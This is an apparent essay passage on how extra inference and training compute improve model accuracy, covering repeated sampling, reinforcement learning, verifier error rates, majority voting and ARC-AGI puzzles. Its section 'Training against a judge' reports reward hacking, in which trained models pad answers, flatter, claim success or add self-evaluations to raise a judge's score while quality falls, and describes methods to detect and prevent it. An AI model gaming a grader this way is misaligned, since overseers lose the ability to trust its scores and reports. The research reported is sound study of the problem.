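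A developer who wants to minimize total compute will rarely put nearly all of it into either training or inference. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, if a tenfold increase in either one reduces the other by a factor of ten, the best split is equal, counting inference over all the model's uses. At Jones's rate, where a tenfold increase in training compute reduces inference compute by a factor of 15, training's share would be about 54%.

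### How accuracy grows in recent models

The clearest recent evidence of steady gains from extra compute comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two scenarios, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The models could see the result of each action before choosing the next, so much of the extra compute went into revising their approach after feedback.

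On a larger set of narrow cyber tasks, the models solved about 8% of them only after the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some of those took 50 million. AISI reports that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Similarly, every tenfold increase in attempts brought another of the five invented problems within reach. The number of tokens needed rises quickly. If each doubling adds five points, going from 40% to 80% takes eight doublings, or 256 times as many tokens.

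Other tests do reach plateaus. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers* (2025) found that the accuracy of 19 open models rose with compute and then levelled off, sooner on school-level problems than on contest mathematics or GPQA. This doesn't contradict the formula for repeated attempts, because the models answered each question in a single pass and no verifier picked out successes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size and unlimited submissions, in some cases with minimal feedback on whether they were correct. It concludes that scores at a fixed budget give an incomplete picture of what models can do.

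Coverage can also level off within any realistic number of attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5 in 2025 on a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Coverage rose more slowly with each doubling of the number of runs and seemed likely to stay below 50%. Adding all the runs Epoch AI had from other models raised coverage to 57%.

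Those limits applied to the models of the time. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that two versions of a later model each solved a problem in the hardest tier that no model had solved before. One appeared to have found an old paper with a shortcut. The other succeeded in one of ten additional runs. Repeated attempts therefore still helped once a newer model had a realistic chance of success. Newer models have since done much better.

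## How far training narrows the search

Nearly all of a model's chance of success on each attempt comes from training, and we can put a rough number on how much.

### Counting the search in bits

A 200-token program written with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is one of 100,000²⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, possible strings. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and n bits can single out one possibility among 2ⁿ. Singling out one of these strings therefore takes about 3,320 bits.

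Now suppose a trained model writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts, so its success probability p is 0.001. What remains of the search is

−log₂ p = log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits

Training narrows the search by 3,310 bits, leaving the last ten to repeated attempts. Each doubling of the number of attempts covers one more bit, so a trillion attempts cover about 40. No feasible number of random guesses could therefore replace training, but about 1,000 times as many attempts can make up for a ten-bit gap between two models.

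The figure of 3,320 bits is too high, because many strings may be correct. If a program contains 20 names and each could be any of 1,000 words, about 10⁶⁰ versions work equally well. A random search has to find only one of them, which takes about 3,120 bits. In general, if M of N strings are correct, a random search needs log₂(N/M) bits. Nobody knows M for most real tasks, so we can't say exactly how many bits training has removed. We can estimate the ten bits that remain without knowing M, because p already includes every correct version, and running the model and counting successes gives an estimate of p.

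Small improvements in training can save many attempts. For a 200-token program, a p of 0.001 means each token has, on average, a 96.6% chance of keeping the program correct. If training raises that chance to 99%, p rises to 0.13, leaving only three bits of search.

### What each method removes

Pretraining removes most of the bits of search by teaching a model to imitate human work. People have published a great deal of working code and valid mathematics, and a model that has learned to predict such text assigns little probability to gibberish. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues on why a low loss isn't enough. The success of later training and search depends on how much probability the pretrained model gives to good answers, which its loss doesn't measure directly.

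Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises the probability of answers that the model already produces sometimes. In a common version called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and the training software gives each attempt a score relative to the group:

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one attempt in 16 succeeds, it scores about +3.9 and each failure scores about −0.26. But if all 16 fail, every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the rewards on the problems it most needs to learn.

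| Chance of success per attempt | Bits left to search | Chance that a group of 16 contains a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1.6% |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 0.0016% |

Feedback narrows the search while the model works on a particular problem. Learning only that an attempt failed provides very little information when nearly all attempts fail, but an error message that identifies the one faulty line in a 200-line program can provide up to 7.6 bits.

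Feedback can also supply facts that the model doesn't have. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. The model has to look up the film to get the director's name before it can search for the director's nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, trying again doesn't help unless it guesses.

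### Turning search results into training data

A search that uses a lot of compute produces correct answers, and developers can train the next model on them. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes reinforcement learning as a way of generating data, where developers use compute and a verifier to find good answers, then train the model to predict them.

Suppose a company pays for 1,000 attempts to solve a problem. If training on that solution and similar ones raises p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 0.001 to 0.1, the next customer with a similar problem needs about ten attempts. If the training also helps with harder problems, those that had 17 bits of search left may now have about ten, which puts them within reach of the next round. Each round trains the model on solutions found with inference compute, so everyone who uses the model later benefits.

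This works only if practice on solved problems helps with unsolved ones. Otherwise the company is only storing answers to problems it has already solved. The first round also needs some successes to start from, which is one reason AI companies buy so many worked examples from experts.

AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, is an example of this loop. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. The team automatically translated millions of mathematics problems into Lean, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove them. For very hard problems, it also generated millions of variants of the problem and trained on those before trying the original again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest of the contest. The computation took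 days, far longer than contestants get.

A developer can also use one model's answers to train another. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on the FrontierMath problems in April 2025. By that December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score and cost about a third as much. Likely causes include training on earlier models' reasoning, better methods, and training for shorter reasoning. Epoch AI warns that models trained to imitate others tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the saving may not extend to other work.

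Cai and colleagues used a teacher to get past the problems on which every attempt fails. They ran each model up to 256 times per problem, then chose ten problems it could barely solve and ten just beyond its reach. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to those 20, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, and ran the whole process three times. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. With reinforcement learning alone, it fell by half a point. A few dozen examples can therefore make a difference on problems where p is close to zero, but the missing information came from the teacher, and developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use as a teacher.

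### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, the loop will stop at the limits of pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about nine percentage points after 128 attempts.

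The team also found that the original models could solve nearly every contest problem that the trained models solved. The original models gave high probability to the trained models' reasoning. When the researchers read correct answers to very hard problems, they found valid reasoning behind most of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but loses some of the rarer ones. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's reasoning let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

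Other researchers soon objected. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model, ProRL, for much longer and argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that the original model fails even after extensive sampling. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model two operations separately and withheld every example that combined them. Reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them.

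Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, rechecked whether the original models overtake the trained ones. The study compared nine publicly available trained models, including ProRL and four that Yue and colleagues had used, with their originals on the same 1,000 problems. Only one original convincingly overtook its trained version, and even that result disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons.

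Token limits explain some of the confusion. Original models tend to write longer answers, so a limit cuts off more of them. At 8,000 tokens, one original model hit the limit on 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. Yang therefore ran a cleaner test with 1,060 new competition problems and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them ProRL, fell behind their original model between 11 and 63 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss.

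Yang traced the losses to 2% to 3% of the problems that the original model could solve. Training helped with hard problems on average, but these became practically impossible for the trained model, which kept giving the same wrong answer. For instance, the original model solved two contest problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL, solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Most of these losses persisted even when Yang started the model off with up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning.

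So the effect that Yue and colleagues reported does occur, but it is smaller and less general than they thought. Results can also go either way on a small set of problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports results for a Qwen model given 1,024 attempts at each AIME contest question, before and after training in mathematics. The number of questions it solved at least once fell from 27 to 25 out of 30 on one year's contest and rose from 23 to 25 on the next year's. In programming, a model trained on both mathematics and code solved 12 problems that the original model never solved, but failed on 22 that the original had solved.

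Counting solved problems can't show whether a trained model has learned a new method. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a small artificial world where they could check this. They trained a model from scratch to replace strings of letters according to fixed rules, one rule at a time, then gave it puzzles to reduce to a single letter. Many were too long to finish within 256 tokens one rule at a time, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", a valid shortcut turns "bae" straight into "a".

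On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of the 32 test puzzles in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve puzzles at those levels within 16 attempts. During training, it first got better at using single rules, then started combining them, and by the end mostly reused shortcuts it had found earlier. Training rewarded only well-formed steps and the right final letter.

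The researchers also tried training only on the model's successful attempts. The model improved faster at first but soon levelled off, because it copied everything in those attempts, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same puzzle, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures. The researchers saw a similar gain when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

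Combining known skills doesn't always work, though. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that a model that had seen two-part problems learned to solve longer chains through reinforcement learning. A model that had seen none didn't improve, even though it could do each part separately. That conflicts with the result of Yuan and colleagues. Qu offers a plausible explanation, based on experiments with three small models. Reinforcement learning can build on a complete solution that the model finds by chance during training. Knowing all the parts is not enough if the model never finds one, but a modest number of worked combinations can supply the first successes.

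Tools may give models more opportunities to combine skills. Zhai and colleagues used 200 practice questions to train a model to search for information. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that needed two linked searches, the model solved 77 before training and 81 after. It gained five questions and lost one, so the increase could easily be chance. A version trained on expert examples of the same practice questions solved only 73.

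The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a new ability. A test with 1,024 attempts can find only solutions within about ten bits of the model's present behaviour, meaning those it reaches at least once in roughly a thousand attempts. Even random typing would succeed eventually, so "the model could already do it" has to mean within some realistic number of attempts. If training raises the chance of success per attempt from one in a billion to one in ten, one researcher can call that a new ability and another can call it a more reliable old one. Either way, someone with an ordinary budget can now solve the problem. For the substitution view, the important question is whether training can keep bringing distant solutions within reach. The letter puzzles show that it can, through a series of steps that each succeed often enough for the model to learn from, but they don't establish how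 often real problems offer such steps.

### What more reinforcement learning costs

Even if the loop can continue, it may come to require too much compute. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), argues that it soon will. He estimates from the slopes of OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference. Comparisons between later OpenAI models fit this pattern. With about ten times as much reinforcement learning, o3 could match its predecessor o1 while using a third as many tokens.

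Reinforcement learning is likely to give poor returns on compute because it provides so little information. A model learns something from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the result was right or wrong, which is at most one bit. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

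He thinks this type of training looked like a bargain because companies started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times as much adds only 9% or so to the total. Once it takes as much as pretraining, which xAI seemed to have reached with its Grok 4 model in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by

(1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5

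Ord estimates that a company would need a million times as much reinforcement learning compute to get an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For Grok 4, that would take about five years of the world's electricity.

Ord's figure of a million is very sensitive to his assumptions. He starts from 100 times as much pretraining, which he takes to be worth about 1,000 times as much inference, and then squares that to convert inference into reinforcement learning. At the rate Jones measured for the board game Hex, 100 times as much training compute is worth only about 225 times as much inference, and the final figure is about 50,000, which would still be unaffordable.

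Epoch AI's main objection is that reinforcement learning methods improve. In one comparison, a newer method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in compute, though on a much smaller scale than OpenAI's. OpenAI also had little reason to save compute on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of its total compute. Another objection is that extra inference cannot replace reinforcement learning on some tasks. Epoch AI says reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference, although doing them usually takes long outputs.

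I find Ord's argument convincing as a warning about repeating the same method with more compute.

It is weaker as a forecast of what later models will cost to run, because companies can train those models on answers that earlier models found using a lot of compute. Better methods would also change the slopes that his estimates depend on.

### Searching for answers that nobody has

Contest problems have known solutions, and models may have trained on similar ones. Open research problems are a harder test of what search can do when p starts near zero.

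AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, searches for better programs. A language model reads earlier programs and their scores and proposes changes. An automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones go into the next round. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. The team says thousands of samples from the language model can be enough, whereas an earlier system, FunSearch, used millions.

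These problems suit the method because their scores can register partial progress. If the task is to pack shapes into the smallest possible box, any reduction in the box's size improves the score. The chance of reaching the final answer in one attempt may be tiny, but the search can get there through many small improvements that are each fairly likely. A proof usually has no such score, since an argument with one missing step may be nearly finished or hopeless.

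Models have nevertheless started to prove open results. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten problems, found by an early version of its GPT-6 Astra model. The proofs are available in Lean, and Quartz (2026) reports that they contain no unproved steps. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an OpenAI statement that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total. The programmer Simon Willison understood the figure as $2,000 for each problem, which would still be small for a result that mathematicians had sought for a decade or more.

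But Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. Solving ten of 12 problems would suggest that p was high for problems of this kind, while solving ten of 5,000 would suggest that p was usually near zero and that OpenAI had found the exceptions.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids this difficulty by fixing the list of problems. Of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, 652 were still open in August 2026, and Bloom chose 68 of them for their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems tested, solved two of the 68 problems (3%), at a total cost of at most $20,400, or $10,200 per solution. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, the number solved reportedly rose to five.

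Spending about 11 times as much brought only three more solutions. This fits the earlier finding that coverage rises slowly when problems differ greatly in difficulty, though the total may include attempts by weaker systems. The failures leave p uncertain for the remaining problems, and the cost depends heavily on p. If a $300 attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, the average cost of a solution is $300,000. If the chance is one in a million, the average cost is $300 million, and waiting for a better model would probably cost less.

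By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 of the 68 originally unsolved problems as solved, including solutions by people and by AI systems outside the official test. The count shows that many problems left unsolved in the first test were solved soon afterwards, but it doesn't measure what one model can do on a fixed budget.

OpenAI released a much larger collection that month in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs, which anyone can run through the checker, although a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have to read those one by one.

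## When answers cannot be checked reliably

Most verifiers miss some errors. For example, a mathematician reading an informal proof can overlook a gap. These misses matter more when a system makes many attempts, because every wrong attempt has a chance of being accepted.

### The arithmetic of false positives

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a problem are right, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts all 100 right answers and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 34% of the accepted answers are right. With a million attempts, the proportion would be the same.

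In general, let p be the success probability, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts (its false positive rate). The share of accepted answers that are right is

tp / [tp + f(1 − p)]

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. Iyengar calls the result the precision ceiling, because a system that submits a randomly chosen accepted answer can't succeed more often than this, however many attempts it makes. In the example, its chance of success grows like this:

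| Attempts | Perfect verifier | Verifier that accepts 2% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 34% |

The imperfect verifier is nearly as good as the perfect one for the first ten attempts. By 100 attempts, the system is close to its ceiling of 34%, so more attempts barely help.

Harder problems need stricter verifiers. If p, the chance that a single attempt is right, is 1%, the verifier can accept no more than about 0.1% of wrong answers for nine in ten accepted answers to be right. If p is 0.1%, the limit is about 0.01%. A verifier that accepts one wrong answer in 50 supplies about 5.6 bits of information, which is less than the 6.6 bits needed to find a right answer when p is 1%.

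A second verifier with the same error rates would cut the 198 accepted wrong answers to about four if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In practice, verifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar studied eight model judges, which are language models prompted to grade answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of them. A single judge accepted 51% of wrong answers, and a majority vote of nine judgments accepted 53%. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges agreed less about wrong answers, using nine judgments reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by about a quarter.

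### Majority voting

A system with no verifier can still make many attempts and submit its most common answer. This works well if wrong answers are scattered. If the right answer appears in 30% of attempts and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the most common answer across a large number of attempts will almost certainly be right, even though most attempts fail.

But suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of giving the right answer and a 40% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, with the rest scattered among other answers. A vote among 100 attempts is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is right less than 0.01% of the time. The right answer is almost certain to be among the 100, but the vote usually doesn't select it.

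In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call the limit on voting the modal ceiling, which is the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. They measured it using attempts that other researchers had released, with 10,000 per problem on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and 256 per problem on MATH-500 (competition problems). The last row comes from Iyengar.

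| Problems and model | One attempt | Majority vote | At least one attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.2 1B | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 27% | About 43% | 98% |

On MATH-500, voting stopped improving after about 64 attempts. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so most of the 45% that voting solved were problems where the right answer was the most common one but appeared no more than half the time. The warning in the paper's title applies to individual problems whose most common answer is wrong, but average accuracy was still higher with voting than with a single attempt.

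Bay and Yearick also describe a correlation ceiling, which limits how much repeated attempts reveal about a model's average score. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem, n attempts are worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. They found a ρ of 0.4 to 0.6 across the GSM8K and MATH problems, mainly because some problems are much harder than others. For estimating the average score, 10,000 attempts at one problem are therefore worth only about two independent attempts, and a tester should add problems instead. This isn't why voting stalls. Once they accounted for difficulty, attempts at the same problem were almost independent.

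The same formula helps explain why adding judges helps so little. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine different judge models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Accuracy often levels off early too when the system picks the answer that a verifier scores highest. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) studied 185 collections of scored answers in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*. The median accuracy curve came within about three percentage points of its best value after ten attempts. If the verifier also guides the search, it can mistakenly discard good partial solutions. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that guided search beat plain repeated sampling with few samples but eventually did worse as the number grew.

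### Code that passes its tests

Software tests are among the better verifiers, but they still accept wrong programs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often this happens on two sets of short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used each set's original tests as the verifier, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether the accepted programs were correct. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

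Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. For several models, the percentage of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on its first attempt, so no number of attempts could bring these models up to GPT-4o's level with those tests as the verifier.

Wrong programs also made up a growing share of the results as the number of attempts rose, even though individual attempts didn't get worse. The models solved the easy tasks early, so later attempts went to the hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

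Stroebl and colleagues then gave each right program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all, though at low penalties some models benefited from many more attempts. These results come from older models and short tasks, but a user who would lose a lot from a hidden bug should still stop earlier than a coverage curve suggests.

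Iyengar found an apparently opposite pattern, in which stronger models' wrong programs passed the tests more often. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Both results can hold because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while the other result concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. That second share can be lower for a stronger model because it writes far fewer wrong programs. For example, if the stronger model gets 900 of 1,000 programs right and 31 of its 100 wrong ones pass, only 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If the weaker model gets 100 right and about 14 of its 900 wrong ones pass, 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

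### Getting more from weak verifiers

Combining many weak verifiers and giving the more accurate ones more weight can improve selection, but it is hard to tell which are accurate without knowing the right answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called Weaver, which turns each verifier's scores into accept-or-reject votes and records how often each pair of verifiers agrees. If two verifiers make independent mistakes, they agree more often than chance only because both votes depend on whether the answer is right, so Weaver can use the agreement rates to work out how accurate each verifier is. It needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how many of the model's answers are right.

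Weaver combined 33 verifiers to choose among 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave to each question. Averaged over four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, the first answer was right 68.4% of the time, a majority vote 72.2% and Weaver's choice 87.7%. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%, so Weaver closed nearly 80% of the gap between voting and perfect selection. Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models (models trained to score answers) gave only 69.1%. Running all 33 verifiers takes a lot of compute, but a small model trained to imitate their combined score kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut the compute used for checking by at least 97%.

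Weaver had trouble on a very hard contest set where few of the answers to choose from were right. In Iyengar's check, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500 but only about 43% on graduate-level science questions, less than a single model judge achieved. The check used an older model's answers and a larger set of science questions, so it doesn't refute the original result. But it suggests that Weaver may not work equally well on all kinds of questions and should be tested before it is used on a new kind.

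Iyengar's October 2026 study turns that kind of test into a method. A developer first runs a pilot on tasks with known answers, typically making 8 to 64 attempts at each. The pilot shows how hard the tasks are, how often the verifier errs and whether different models fail on the same problems. A formula then predicts how best to divide a compute budget among more attempts, a second model and more checking. On new tasks, the best version of the method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

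Using a verifier was sometimes worse than using none. With one attempt at each of a set of real software faults, submitting every attempt fixed 32.5% of the faults. Submitting only the attempts a model judge approved fixed 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs. Mixing models also helped less than it would have if their failures were independent. Adding Gemma 7B to Llama 3 8B gained 1.6 points on MATH instead of five.

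*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that doesn't require checking the target answer. A model writes practice problems related to the one it needs to solve, each with a reference program that produces the right outputs, so a computer can grade attempts at them. One copy of the model trains on these problems. Another copy writes them and gets the highest reward when the first copy solves them half the time.

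The test used contest programming problems that an 8-billion-parameter model solved at least once but in less than 70% of attempts. Self-play raised the share of correct programs by 35 percentage points without any verifier for the target problems. It did better than majority voting when the correct program was the second most common or rarer, and slightly worse when the correct program was already the most common. It gained almost nothing on problems the model had originally solved in 10% of attempts or fewer.

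Self-play still depends on reliably checking the model's practice answers, though not its final one. This suits programming, because a computer can run any program the model invents. A model that writes its own practice essays would need someone or something to grade them.

### Which work is easiest to check

Stroebl and colleagues surveyed 20 papers on using verifiers with language models. Only eight had a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, and all eight used proof checkers. The table ranks kinds of work from easiest to hardest to check. The order of the last four is a judgement rather than a measurement.

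| Work | Available check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | A formal statement that doesn't match the intended one |
| Code with tests | Running the tests | Cases that the tests leave out, security flaws, poor readability |
| Factual reports | Comparing each claim with its source | Errors in the source, missing facts, misleading emphasis |
| Essays | Readers, or a model judge with a list of criteria | Weak thinking that meets the criteria |
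| Strategy | The outcome, perhaps years later | The part luck played, and how the alternatives would have turned out |
| Research taste | Whether the chosen questions prove fruitful | The value of questions that nobody pursued |

Factual reports are relatively easy to check because a checker can split them into separate claims. But the chance of missing at least one error grows with the number of false claims. If a report contains five false claims and the checker has a 90% chance of catching each one, it will catch all five only 59% of the time.

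Outcomes are weak evidence of whether a strategy was good. Suppose a good strategy succeeds 60% of the time and a mediocre one 50%. One success raises the odds that the strategy was good by a factor of only 1.2, whereas the verifier in the opening example raised the odds that an answer was right by a factor of 50. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing which questions to work on, is even harder to check, because a failed project may have been worth trying.

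Essays also vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong, which makes a weak judge more useful. Suppose the quality of a model's essays follows a bell curve, and the judge's score adds an unrelated error with the same spread. The essay this judge scores highest out of 1,000 would be about 2.3 standard deviations above average in quality, while a perfect judge would pick one 3.2 above average. The weak judge with 1,000 essays does about as well as a perfect judge with 55, so extra attempts still help, though much less efficiently.

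This assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to quality. If the judge prefers long essays and padding makes essays worse, choosing from more essays can favour padding over quality.

### Training against a judge

Training can make such biases worse, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Developers who use reinforcement learning on reports or advice often give a model judge a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether an answer mentions the main risks. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the total becomes the reward.

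*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random error. Judges tend to give higher scores to long answers, flattery, and answers that include claims of success. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score through these biases while true quality stalls or falls.

Gao and colleagues (2023), cited in *RubricArmor* (2026), trained a language model to score well on a learned reward model. Past a certain point, more training lowered its score from a separate reward model that stood in for true quality. *RubricArmor* also cites Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who found that models learned to satisfy the literal wording of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers fell. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work by He and colleagues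 in which models added wordy self-evaluations to their answers, which misled the judge.

The damage is hard to measure without a perfect measure of quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers every 20 training steps with two judges, the one used in training and a stronger one from a different family of models. If one judge were always too generous by the same amount, all its scores would be higher, but this couldn't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. Diverging scores are therefore good evidence of reward hacking. Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence of quality, because they may share a bias.

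Both papers also propose ways to prevent the problem. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* repairs weaknesses in the rubric before training begins. These methods should make rubrics harder to exploit, but neither adds ground truth about what a good answer is.

### People lack perfect verifiers too

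A defender of the substitution view can reply that people write reports and choose strategies without perfect verifiers, so a machine shouldn't need one either. The olympiad system, for example, won a gold medal by choosing among hundreds of written proofs using only other models' judgments.

As the reply says, human-quality work doesn't require perfect checking. But people rarely write 10,000 reports to submit one. A competent person's first draft is often close to acceptable, so a weak check is enough. Suppose an editor approves every good report and 30% of bad ones. If 80% of a writer's reports are good, about 93% of the approved ones will be good. If only 1% are good, only about 3% of the approved ones will be, which makes the editor's check nearly useless.

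A system can therefore rely on the same imperfect checks as people if its chance of success per attempt is close to theirs. If its chance is much lower, more attempts won't make up for this unless it has a much better verifier than people have. This fits the evidence from voting, Weaver and self-play, which can turn a model that is sometimes right into one that is usually right but do little where right answers are very rare.

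For work that is hard to check, extra compute has to improve the attempts themselves, through longer reasoning or better training. Longer reasoning doesn't need an outside verifier, but a weak judge also limits reinforcement learning, which depends on one. Stroebl and colleagues note that wrong answers that pass a verifier can also enter the training data for later models. Developers can train on expert examples instead, but a model that learns inefficiently will need many of them. They can also wait for real outcomes, but more compute won't make the results of a five-year strategy arrive sooner.

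## A test case: the ARC-AGI puzzles and games

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI series so that developers could not easily get a high score by adding training data. Each puzzle follows a different rule, comes with only a few examples, and requires only the basic ideas about objects, shapes and counting that children have by about age four. Official scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish. Because ARC Prize also reports costs, the results show both whether extra compute helps with unfamiliar problems and how much compute a given score takes.

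### A puzzle

The puzzles in the first two versions are coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) shows one with two worked examples. Each input grid contains red line segments, and each output adds light-blue diamonds that are symmetrical about those lines. The solver has to infer this rule and draw the output for a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell is right, and the solver may submit two answers.

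People take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle from the first version, ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Vahdati and colleagues put the average for online workers on a public set at 77%.

### Searching for the rule

The best entry in the first public contest, in 2020, searched by brute force through programs built from simple operations and used no trained model (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). It solved 20% of the private puzzles, and all the entries together solved 49%. No deep learning entry got above 1%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 model scored 0% on a public set.

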